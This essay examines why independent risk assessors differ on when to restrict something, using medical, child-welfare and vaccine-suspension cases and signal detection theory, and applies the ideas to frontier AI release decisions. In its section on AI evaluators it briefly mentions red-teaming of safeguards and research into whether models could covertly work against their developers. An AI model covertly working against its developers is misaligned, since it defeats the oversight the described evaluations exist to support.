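# When independent risk assessors should agree to restrict: shared thresholds for action and their use for frontier AI

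## What does it mean for an assessor to have a threshold?

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, its own staff, outside firms, government institutes and others may study how dangerous it could be. An assessor is any person or body that judges how dangerous something is and then decides, or advises, whether to restrict it. Suppose two assessors independently estimate a 5% chance that releasing a model would lead to serious harm, but one would allow the release while the other would block it. Further testing would not resolve their disagreement if both estimates stayed at 5%. They differ in their threshold for action, which is the probability of serious harm above which an assessor would support restriction.

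Doctors face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to treat a disease that a patient may not have, and social workers face it when they decide whether to intervene in a family. Most of the theory of thresholds comes from medicine and social work.

### Judgement, threshold and decision

The General Assessment and Decision Making model, which grew out of Len Dalgleish's work on child protection, splits such a choice into a judgement, a decision and a threshold. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* (Cheyne, Tucker and colleagues, 2012) applies the model to midwives and obstetricians. In that paper, the judgement is the assessor's estimate of the risk in the case at hand, based on whatever features of the case seem relevant. The decision is a choice between courses of action, one of which may be to do nothing. The threshold is the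 level of judged risk above which the assessor acts.

The judgement changes with the facts of each case, while the threshold depends on how much the assessor minds each possible outcome. Cheyne and colleagues add that past experience shapes the threshold, including distressing events that the assessor lived through or only heard about. They treat it as something people carry from case to case. *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems* (Vis, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2022) used the model to study Norwegian child welfare services. It likewise found no objective measure behind the threshold and attributed it to the decision-maker's views, experience and knowledge.

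Two assessors can reach different decisions because they judge the risk differently or because they have different thresholds, and the decisions alone don't show which. *Advancing the field of decision-making and judgment in child welfare and protection* (Fluke, López López and colleagues, 2020) cites US figures for 2017 in which states accepted between 16% and 98% of child maltreatment referrals, with an average of 42%. The states may have received very different referrals, or their staff may have judged the risk in similar referrals differently or applied different thresholds. The acceptance rates are consistent with all three explanations, and separating them requires studies in which every assessor reads the same case.

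### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

An assessor can make a false alarm, which is restricting something safe, or a miss, which is failing to restrict something dangerous. An assessor who restricts more readily, without getting better at reading the evidence, will have fewer misses but more false alarms. How readily an assessor should restrict depends on how bad each error is.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace the standard answer to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked out almost fifty years earlier the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected cost. The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that an unrestricted release leads to serious harm, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. An assessor who restricts pays only if the model was safe, so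 the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. An assessor who does not restrict pays only if the model was dangerous, so the expected cost of holding off is p × C_miss. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

and gathering the terms in p on one side gives the rule:

restrict when p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so the units used to measure harm don't matter. If a miss is R times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R).

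This explains why the two assessors at the start disagree. The first thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 9 times as bad as restricting a safe one, which gives a threshold of 1/10, or 10%. The second thinks it would be 99 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 1/100, or 1%. Their shared estimate of 5% falls between these thresholds, so the first would release the model and the second would restrict it. If they assessed 100 models, each with a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and five turned out to be dangerous, restricting them all would mean 95 false alarms and releasing them all would mean five misses. The first assessor considers five misses as bad as 45 false alarms and so would rather release them all, while the second considers five misses as bad as 495 false alarms and would rather restrict them all.

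| Cost ratio (miss to false alarm) | Threshold for action | Decision at a 5% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Do not restrict |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | Do not restrict |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | Indifferent |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | Restrict |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | Restrict |

An assessor who tries to be right as often as possible, as in the top row of the table, treats the two errors as equally bad. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) considers that assumption rarely appropriate in medicine. The 5% in the table is unrelated to the 5% significance level used in statistical testing. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) objects to using that convention in policy, because it stays fixed however much harm the errors would do. An assessor who waits for a statistically significant result before restricting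 anything has adopted a standard of proof without considering the consequences of missing a real danger.

Few people could say offhand whether their cost ratio is 40 or 60. Nixon and colleagues think the need to put numbers on every cost in advance is the main reason Pauker and Kassirer's method was never widely adopted. They propose starting from the probability instead and computing (1 − p) / p, the cost ratio at which acting and not acting are equally good. In one of their cases, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so the break-even ratio is about 16. They doubt that leaving her untreated is 16 times as bad as giving her antibiotics she does not need, so they would wait. For the AI model at 5%, the break-even ratio is 19, and each assessor only has to say whether wrongly releasing it would be more than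 19 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. This is much easier than giving an exact ratio, but it gets harder as the probability shrinks. At a risk of 0.1% the break-even ratio is 999, and probably no one has reliable intuitions about whether one outcome is 999 times as bad as another.

Treating correct decisions as harmless is a simplification that sometimes matters. Wynants and colleagues give the example of a suspected ovarian tumour, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. The harm is 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a detected one, since treatment does not save everybody, and 5 for an unnecessary operation. Intervening when there is cancer therefore prevents a harm of 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Similarly, C_miss for an AI model should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If a rival is about to release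 an equally capable model, holding one back may prevent little. Two assessors who are equally worried about the same catastrophe can therefore have different thresholds because one of them doubts that the restriction would work.

The formula, as Wynants and colleagues derive it, also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases given a 5% risk turn out badly. Doctors can check this against patient records, but assessors of the most capable AI models have little data to check against. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the lack of historical data as one reason why risk estimates are hard to produce. The two assessors also need to mean the same thing by "serious harm", over the same period. If one means any major cyberattack within five years and the other means a mass-casualty event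 within one, they have not agreed, even if both say 5%.

### What restricting covers

Restrictive action includes withholding, delaying, limiting, suspending and withdrawing a product. AI developers took several of these actions in autumn 2026. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI was dropping a planned release. A day later, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google had given its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted release and kept it from the general public. Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step and denied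 that a particular security or safety risk had prompted it. So a restriction does not always mean that an assessor found a risk above a threshold.

Some of these actions do much more harm than others if the model is in fact safe, so each one needs its own threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

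Suppose an assessor puts the harm from an unrestricted dangerous AI model at 99 units (all the numbers here are invented). Cancelling the release would prevent all of it, but would waste 11 units if the model was safe. Limiting access to vetted customers would waste only 1 unit, but would prevent about half the harm, say 49 units. Compared with doing nothing, cancellation is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 11 / (11 + 99), or 10%, and limited access is worthwhile above 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. With both options open, the assessor should do nothing below 2%, limit access between 2% and about 17%, and cancel above that, where the extra harm prevented outweighs the extra waste. A single assessor with one set of values therefore has a different threshold for each action, and adding the milder option raises the threshold for the harsher one, here from 10% to about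 17%. If one assessor reports "restrict" and another reports "do not restrict", they may differ only because they had different restrictions in mind.

Whether the restriction or the release can be undone also matters. A developer can lift a delay when better evidence comes in, so a mistaken delay loses some weeks of use and revenue, whereas the losses from a permanent cancellation keep growing. That argues for a lower threshold for temporary measures, although Amodei described even the setbacks to Anthropic's launches as costly. Some releases are impossible to reverse, most clearly the publication of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. According to a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, anyone who has the weights can strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A company that serves a model from its own computers can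 limit the damage from a miss by suspending the model after the first sign of trouble, but it can't do this once it has published the weights. The same 5% could therefore justify withholding the weights while allowing ordinary access.

Assessors do not necessarily change their thresholds when the stakes change, though the formula implies they should. Vis and colleagues expected Norwegian social workers to need less evidence to confirm a concern about a parent's drug use or mental illness when the child was younger or the parent was single, because these children have more to lose. They found no such shift in 883 investigated cases. This is one negative result from one country's case files, and it concerns confirming a problem rather than deciding what to do about it. Still, it is a reason to work out thresholds explicitly for each kind of action instead of trusting experienced assessors to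 adjust them.

### Assessors of frontier AI and what they commit to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a chemical weapon. Evaluators often measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what its user already knew. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a set of 600 expert-curated chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI, which built it with a US government centre, tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

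To get from a score of 67% to a probability of harm, an assessor has to consider who would use the model, whether its safeguards would hold, and what a would-be poisoner needs besides correct answers. All of this is part of judging the risk, and the assessor applies the threshold only afterwards. In practice, many assessors skip the probability and choose a test result at which they say "restrict". That cut-off mixes their threshold with their view of how good the test is.

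Much of this testing happens inside the companies. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine automated tests with red-teaming, where researchers try to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic evaluates its models in-house too and has argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. Outside evaluators have a growing role. OpenAI has given four of them access to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR looks at alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce searches for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models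 while they are still in training. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of such evaluators.

Governments have their own assessors. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network of such institutes, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The American member, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates advanced models for the Commerce Department, but its position is unsettled. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)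 found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Under a voluntary scheme, a government assessor may have a risk threshold of 1% and a developer one of 10%, in which case the developer will release a model whose risk they both put at 5%.

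Developers have tried to settle some of these choices ahead of time through if-then commitments. In the general form given by the Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, or even development, until they are. In the primer's main example, the "if" is a tripwire, the point at which the model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

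Such a commitment contains a threshold for action even if it never mentions a probability of harm. Whoever writes it has decided beforehand that a model with that ability and without those safeguards would be too dangerous to release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds like this because abilities are easier to measure than risks. People with very different views on how soon, if ever, a model will meet the condition can still sign the same conditional promise. But they have to interpret the condition in the same way, and if it includes a phrase like "substantial chance", one assessor might consider it met at 10% and another at 50%.

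## Why do assessors reach different decisions on the same evidence?

Assessors who have read the same evidence may decide differently for five common reasons. They may interpret a vague phrase like "substantial chance" differently, estimate the risk differently, or give different weight to false alarms and misses. Their judgement may also vary from one occasion to the next for no good reason, which is known as noise. Or they may be under pressure from managers, colleagues or the public, and may not want to be the only one to disagree.

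Researchers have separated these causes best in medicine and child protection, where they can give the same written case to dozens of people. Such direct comparisons are rare among governments. The closest is probably from March 2021, when regulators across Europe saw much the same reports of rare blood clots after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and some countries suspended its use while others continued.

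### Different estimates of the risk

Girard, Collinot and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare professionals interpersonal variability and determinants of medical decision thresholds*, surveyed 85 midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians at one Paris maternity hospital about babies born before 26 weeks of pregnancy. These babies can survive only with intensive treatment, which may still end in death or disability, and the alternative is palliative care. The researchers described five kinds of case and asked how likely each baby was to survive without severe complications if treated intensively. For a baby born just after 23 weeks and weighing 500 to 600 grams, the median answer was 10%, but a quarter of the staff put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it between 20% and 62.5%. For a baby born at 25 weeks, the answers ranged from about 6% to 100%.

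All 85 people worked in the same hospital and were asked about its results, so its records could in principle show whose estimates were most accurate. Assessors of a new AI model lack such records, so there is little reason to expect their estimates to agree more closely than those 85 people's did, even when they have all read the same test report.

### Different weights on the two errors

The Paris questionnaire also asked for thresholds, expressed as probabilities of a good outcome rather than of harm because active care makes sense only if the baby has a good enough chance. The median member of staff ruled out active care below a 15% chance of survival without severe complications and considered it obligatory above 80%. Individual thresholds varied widely. One member of staff ruled out active care below 70%, while another considered it obligatory above 30%. If those two had agreed that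 a baby's chance was 50%, the first would have ruled out active care and the second would have considered it obligatory.

Girard and colleagues checked whether more optimistic staff set different thresholds for treatment. They divided the staff into four groups by their estimates for the smallest babies, then compared the chance of survival at which each group began to find active care reasonable. The median was 60% in three groups and 50% in the most optimistic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 20 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a weak link, but you could evidently infer little about a colleague's threshold from their estimate. For babies born at 25 weeks, the median estimate and the median threshold for "reasonable" were both 60%. Before any discussion, the staff would therefore probably have split roughly in half over whether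 active care was reasonable, and those against it would have included both people with low estimates and people with high thresholds. The hospital discusses each case in a team meeting and then with the parents.

Researchers can isolate the threshold by telling everyone the risk. Daymont, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Variability of physicians’ thresholds for neuroimaging in children with recurrent headache*, did this with 114 Canadian physicians. The physicians imagined writing a guideline for children with recurring headaches, a few of whom have a treatable brain disease. In this scenario, a well-tested prediction rule had sorted the children into six risk groups, and the physicians said whether they would recommend a routine brain scan for each group. The last column of the table gives the break-even cost ratio, (1 − p) / p, for each level of risk, p.

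| Risk of treatable disease | Physicians recommending a scan | Break-even cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 99% | 9 |
| 4% | 93% | 24 |
| 1% | 54% | 99 |
| 0.4% | 25% | 249 |
| 0.01% | 4% | 9,999 |

Nearly all the physicians agreed on scanning when the risk was 4% or higher, but at 1% they split almost evenly. Roughly two in five had a threshold between 1% and 4%, which implies that they considered missing a disease 24 to 99 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Five would have scanned even at a risk of one in 10,000. All five said that a rule could predict the risk accurately, which suggests that they didn't choose to scan because they distrusted the stated risk.

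Daymont and colleagues found that specialty and experience predicted whether a physician would recommend a scan at a 1% risk. None of the 13 beliefs they asked about did, including whether a family's anxiety or the cost to society should count, so they could not trace the differences to any particular values. At that level of risk, 67% of specialists recommended a scan, compared with 39% of community paediatricians, as did 41% of physicians with more than 15 years in practice, compared with 63% of newer ones. Only 35% of the people invited replied, and early respondents favoured scanning more than late ones, so the balance among all the physicians invited may lean further against scanning.

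Cheyne and colleagues tested the model of judgement and threshold on 122 Scottish midwives and 12 obstetricians, using invented cases. Each participant read 72 descriptions of a woman whose labour was causing concern in a midwife-led unit. The descriptions varied in ten factors, including the baby's condition and problems with transport. Participants rated how suitable the woman was to stay, then decided whether to transfer her to an obstetrician-led unit. Midwives from different kinds of unit and obstetricians gave similar ratings and relied mostly on the same factors, above all the baby's condition, but their decisions varied widely. In one group of midwives from remote units, one transferred 25% of the women and another 93%. The obstetricians ranged from 1% to 96%, perhaps because they normally receive these patients rather than decide whether to send them.

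Cheyne and colleagues conclude that the variation came mainly from differences in thresholds. That is plausible, but the similarity in ratings is clearest when group averages are compared. Within a typical group, individuals' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 10 points on a 100-point scale, so someone who transferred nearly every woman may have seen somewhat more danger in the cases as well as tolerating less of it.

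### Different readings of the same words

Laws can be as vague about probabilities as AI developers' commitments are. In the United States, doctors must report possible child abuse when they have "reasonable suspicion". German doctors are not obliged to report it, but under German law a report is warranted when there are "gewichtige Anhaltspunkte" (weighty evidence). *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,581 German paediatricians, surveyed in 2019 and 2020, with 1,249 in Pennsylvania who answered the same questions in 2005.

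Most doctors said these phrases required at least a 50% probability of abuse (78% of the Germans and 69% of the Americans). The most common answer was 80% in Germany and 50% in Pennsylvania. Answers varied more within each country than between the two, so doctors with similar training, working under the same law, interpreted the same phrase very differently.

Many doctors also contradicted themselves. The researchers asked how probable abuse must be, and how high it must rank among the possible explanations for a child's injuries, before suspicion was reasonable. An explanation with a probability above 50% must rank first, because all the others together have less than 50%. An explanation in third place can't have a probability above one third. Yet the vast majority of doctors required a probability of at least 50%, and the vast majority also accepted abuse in second to fifth place. Berthold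 and colleagues found this inconsistency within individuals as well as across the groups. Doctors' answers to one question accounted for only 31% of the variation in their answers to the other. A doctor could therefore report a child after ranking the possible explanations but not after estimating the probability of abuse.

Only about 9% of the invited Germans took part, so the exact German figures are unreliable. In Pennsylvania 60% responded, and doctors there also contradicted themselves.

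### Noise

An assessor who has a fixed threshold and understands the rule perfectly may still judge the same case differently on another day. An organisation can measure this by showing assessors some cases twice, or by having several assessors judge the same cases independently, and comparing the answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit.

Cheyne and colleagues repeated 18 of the cases in their study to test how consistently each participant rated them. The average correlation between a participant's first and second ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 would mean that the first rating did not help predict the second. Obstetricians and the different groups of midwives were about equally inconsistent.

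If ratings follow a bell curve and an assessor transfers half of the patients, a correlation of 0.59 implies that roughly 30% of cases would get the opposite decision on a second reading (arccos(0.59) / π), compared with 50% if decisions were made by coin toss. Two midwives with the same underlying view of every case and the same threshold would also disagree about 30% of the time if their ratings were this noisy. Most of the reversals would be in cases near the threshold, where a small change in the rating changes the decision. Ratings of real patients might be less noisy than ratings of a long series of invented ones. Still, a single disagreement between two assessors is weak evidence that they differ in their thresholds or their underlying views.

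### Pressure from colleagues and managers

Daymont and colleagues also asked their physicians whether they would change their recommendation for the children with a 1% risk if everyone else on the committee had chosen the opposite. Forty-five per cent said they would, for the sake of consensus. Those who had opposed scanning were more willing to switch than those who had recommended it (58% against 33%), so a committee that wanted unanimity would probably move towards scanning, even if it started out evenly split. The question was hypothetical, however, and people may hold out more or less firmly in a real meeting.

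Managers and workloads can also change a threshold. In *Networked Decisions*, Keddell and Hyslop studied three child protection offices in New Zealand through 26 interviews and focus groups with 25 social workers. The offices had different thresholds for similar cases, which Keddell and Hyslop attribute to managers' views of which cases were acceptable, each office's size, workload and resources, and how committed it was to keeping families together. Negotiation among staff and differences in rank also affected what happened to a case. Such interviews can identify these influences but can't show how many decisions each one changed.

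### The suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine

In early March 2021, Austria stopped using one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine after a recipient died with multiple blood clots. By 9 March, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg had followed, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. On 11 March, Denmark and two other Nordic countries went further and paused all use of the vaccine (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021, *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*).

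The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, responded that countries could continue to use the vaccine. The EMA evaluates medicines for the whole EU, but governments run their own vaccination campaigns. The EMA knew of 30 cases of clotting among almost 5 million vaccinated people, no more than expected in the general population. Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021), likewise saw no evidence that the vaccine had caused a death reported in Denmark. On 14 March, Italy's medicines agency, AIFA (2021), called the alarm "not justified".

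The German regulator changed its mind on Monday 15 March. In *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut reported a striking cluster of a very rare clot in the brain's veins, together with a shortage of blood platelets. Germany had seen seven possible cases in 1.6 million vaccinations, according to the investors' website London South East. SABC News reported that three of those patients had died. The EMA's earlier comparison had covered clots of every kind, so a few extra cases of one rare kind would hardly have shown up in it. The new cases were a good reason to look again. But the German Federal Government's *COVID-19 vaccinations* also presents the fact that several European states had already stopped using the vaccine as part of what led the regulator to reassess it.

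Italy, France and Spain suspended the vaccine soon after Germany. *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science* (Horowitz and Mueller, 2021) describes how this happened. Italy's health minister learned of the German decision in a call from his counterpart, and warned his prime minister that the public pressure would be unbearable if Italy alone went on using a vaccine that others considered too dangerous. France's health minister, who had said days earlier that there was no reason to suspend, told parliament that France had to listen to the other European countries. AIFA announced the Italian suspension one day after dismissing the alarm, and said it was in line with what other countries had done. The next day AIFA's director general told an Italian newspaper that the vaccine was safe, that its benefit-risk balance was "widely positive" and that the decision to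 suspend it was political, Reuters reported.

By 16 March, 17 of the 27 EU members had suspended the vaccine, according to the list in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which counts Austria even though it had stopped only one batch. Full Fact's *17 countries haven't 'banned' the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* notes that Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, had also paused. Belgium, Greece and Poland were among the EU members not on the list, and the United Kingdom carried on vaccinating.

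On 16 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) repeated in *Investigation of COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca and thromboembolic events continues* that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Two days later it published a preliminary review. About 20 million people in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the review covered 25 cases of the unusual clots, 18 of them in the veins that drain the brain. Doctors had reported 12 cases of clots in these veins among vaccinated people under 50, where the EMA would have expected 1.35 by then. The agency considered a causal link possible but unproven, added a warning to the product information, and again concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

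Most of the countries that had paused the AstraZeneca vaccine resumed using it after about a week, but the Scandinavian ones did not, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. The European Medicines Agency had still not identified age or any other specific risk factor in a further update, *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. Most EU countries nevertheless set age limits, as *‘Erring on the side of rare events’* describes, and Denmark dropped the vaccine altogether. After EU health ministers met on 7 April, the European Commission asked for another review. The European Medicines Agency announced in *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) that it would put the risk of the rare clots in context.

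### Could Germany and the EMA both have been right?

The EMA was judging whether the vaccine did more good than harm across the EU. Germany was deciding whether to give it to people over the next few days, and it had other vaccines. Even if they agreed about the clots, they could have had different thresholds.

Let p be the probability that the vaccine causes the clots, H the harm the clots would do if it does, and B the harm from COVID-19 that would result from withholding the vaccine. If the vaccine does not cause the clots, a pause costs B and achieves nothing. If it does, a pause prevents H but still costs B, so the net saving is H − B. With B as the cost of a false alarm and H − B as the cost of a miss, the threshold formula becomes

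pause when p > B / (B + H − B) = B / H

Suppose the vaccine would kill 10 people if it does cause the clots, and withholding it would lead to 20 deaths from COVID-19 (both numbers are invented). B is then larger than H, so pausing would be wrong even if the link were certain. Now suppose other vaccines could protect most of the same people, so withholding this one would lead to only 4 deaths. The threshold falls to 4/10, and a country should pause if it considers a causal link more than 40% likely. The EMA's position in March resembles the first case. It considered protection against COVID-19 worth more than avoiding the clots, so it could recommend the vaccine without first settling what caused them.

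The German evidence also looked worse than the EMA's. Germany had seven cases in 1.6 million vaccinations, or about 4.4 per million, while the EMA had 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins among 20 million people, or 0.9 per million. By 19 March the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut had received reports of about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. Small numbers and uneven reporting make this comparison rough. But some countries had given the vaccine mainly to younger people, who accounted for most of the unusual clots and were at lower risk from COVID-19, so a country's estimate of the risk could reasonably depend on whom it was vaccinating.

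There was also a case against the pause. Vaccines of every kind were scarce in March 2021, so a dose of another vaccine given to one person was unavailable to someone else. Alternatives were easier to use in April, when Italian officials expected supplies to grow and redistributed doses to limit the disruption from their own change of policy (Fortune, 2021). Germany's pause also caused harms that the calculation above leaves out. Karl Lauterbach, a health expert in one of the governing parties, called it a "big mistake" because it undermined trust in a vaccine the country urgently needed. Using daily data from eight Western countries, Petersen and colleagues found that the suspensions and the news about them made people less willing to be vaccinated in several of those countries. An assessor that counts only domestic harms will also ignore the effects of its decision on neighbouring countries,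 some of which relied heavily on the AstraZeneca vaccine.

The German statements cite the new cases and the need for caution, so it is hard to tell how much the supply of other vaccines mattered. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* criticises countries generally for a lack of transparency in making these decisions. Germany's greater caution was defensible if other vaccines could fill most of the gap and the pause was short. The same caution would have been much harder to defend in a country with little supply of other vaccines.

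### Which disagreements are mistakes?

If two people at the Paris hospital put the same baby's chance of healthy survival at 1% and 40%, at least one of them is badly wrong, whatever they think about disability or intensive care. That person may not have been careless, because sensible people can make very different estimates when there is little data, and it may take years to find out who was closer. Noise is also a mistake, since a midwife who reads the same evidence twice and would transfer the patient the first time but keep her the second has contradicted herself, which no difference in values can explain.

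Doctors who disagree about "reasonable suspicion" are harder to blame. One who requires a probability of 80% and another who requires 30% may both be following the law faithfully, because the law doesn't specify a probability. Whoever writes such a rule can prevent much of the disagreement by defining its terms. A doctor who gives incompatible answers about their own threshold has made a mistake, although a vague rule makes that mistake easy.

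Good decision-making requires some differences in threshold. The Scottish midwives who worked far from a hospital transferred 60% of the women, while those working near or alongside one transferred 46%. The journey from the most remote units took up to four hours, so it was more dangerous to wait until a problem became obvious. Distance can explain the gap of 14 percentage points between the two averages, but not the gap of 68 points between two midwives in the same remote group. A higher threshold may also be sensible in an overstretched New Zealand office, where an unnecessary investigation does more harm because it takes staff away from other families. It is still unfair to a child who would have received help from the office in the next district.

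Other differences come from values, and evidence alone will not remove them. Girard and colleagues compare their Paris results with an earlier survey of newborn specialists in three other countries. The median threshold above which doctors considered active care obligatory was an 80% chance of healthy survival in Paris, compared with 50% in Sweden, 30% in England and 25% in the Netherlands. Survival statistics can't show which threshold is right, because that depends on how one compares a death with a life with severe disability. A health service may still want more consistency. In France, the share of these babies given active care ranges from 20% to 80% across regions, so the outcome depends partly on where the parents live.

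Pressure can lead to either kind of disagreement. If Italy's government believed that its citizens would refuse a vaccine their neighbours had suspended, it had a practical reason to pause, because the vaccine would have prevented fewer illnesses. If it mainly wanted to avoid blame, the pause protected ministers more than patients. In both cases the suspension was weak evidence that the vaccine was dangerous, and the head of Italy's regulator still considered it safe. Counting the 17 suspensions as 17 independent findings of danger would have greatly overstated the evidence against the vaccine.

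## How can a difference in threshold be told from a difference in skill?

An assessor may restrict more often than a colleague because they worry more about missing a dangerous case, or because they are worse at telling dangerous cases from safe ones and restrict more often to compensate. Agreeing on how bad a miss is relative to an unnecessary restriction could bring the decisions of two equally skilled assessors closer, but it would do little to help an assessor who misreads the evidence.

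Signal detection theory can separate a difference in threshold from a difference in skill because it describes each assessor by two numbers, one for each. Psychologists use it to study how people detect faint sights, and Cheyne and colleagues used it to analyse the Scottish midwives' transfer decisions.

### Signal detection theory

Suppose an assessor reduces all the evidence about an AI model to a single score, x, where higher means more alarming. Scores for safe models follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Scores for dangerous models follow the same curve shifted to the right, N(d′,1). The size of the shift, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures skill. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the assessor can do no better than guess, while at d′ = 4 they barely overlap. Noise lowers d′ because it spreads both curves out.

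The assessor restricts a model when x is above the cut-off, c. Moving c trades misses against false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

The best cut-off follows from the cost formula, under which an assessor with a cost ratio of R should restrict when the odds of danger exceed 1 to R. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a dangerous model is than a safe one to produce that score. So the assessor should restrict when

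likelihood ratio > β, where β = prior odds of safety / R

Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin (2011) prove that a rule of this form has the lowest expected cost whatever the shape of the two distributions. For the bell curves here, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is exp(x·d′ − d′²/2), as lecture notes from NYU show. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

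c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two curves. The other term moves the cut-off up if dangerous models are rare and down if misses are very harmful. It has more effect when d′ is small, because an assessor who learns little from the evidence relies more on what they believed beforehand.

### Two assessors with the same values

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and two assessors both consider a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The prior odds of safety are 9 to 1, so β = 9/9 = 1. Since ln(1) = 0, the best cut-off is d′/2. An assessor with d′ = 2 should use a cut-off of 1, and a less skilled one with d′ = 1 should use 0.5.

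Both assessors have the same threshold for action. Each restricts a model when, on their own reading of the evidence, it has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If they each assess 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, the skilled assessor will restrict 84 dangerous models and 143 safe ones, or about 23% of the total. The less skilled assessor will restrict 69 dangerous models and 278 safe ones, or about 35% of the total.

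Suppose a third assessor is as skilled as the better one (d′ = 2) but considers a miss 21 times as bad as a false alarm. This assessor would also restrict about 35% of the models, but would miss only 8% of the dangerous ones. The restriction rate alone can't distinguish a cautious expert from a mediocre assessor with ordinary values, so someone has to find out which models were dangerous to tell the two apart.

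Low skill doesn't always lead to more restriction. In the table, the share of dangerous models stays at 10% while the cost ratio varies. "Misses" are a percentage of the dangerous models.

| Cost ratio (miss to false alarm) | d′ = 2: restricts | d′ = 2: misses | d′ = 1: restricts | d′ = 1: misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 6% | 54% | 0.8% | 96% |
| 9 to 1 | 23% | 16% | 35% | 31% |
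| 99 to 1 | 62% | 1.4% | 97% | 0.2% |

At 99 to 1, the less skilled assessor restricts nearly everything and so misses less than the skilled one. Anyone who saw only these results would probably conclude that the less skilled assessor cared more about safety. At 1 to 1, the less skilled assessor restricts almost nothing and looks complacent. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024) derive the same pattern for doctors in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*. The less a doctor can tell from examining a patient, the more the doctor relies on the treatment that seems right for the average patient.

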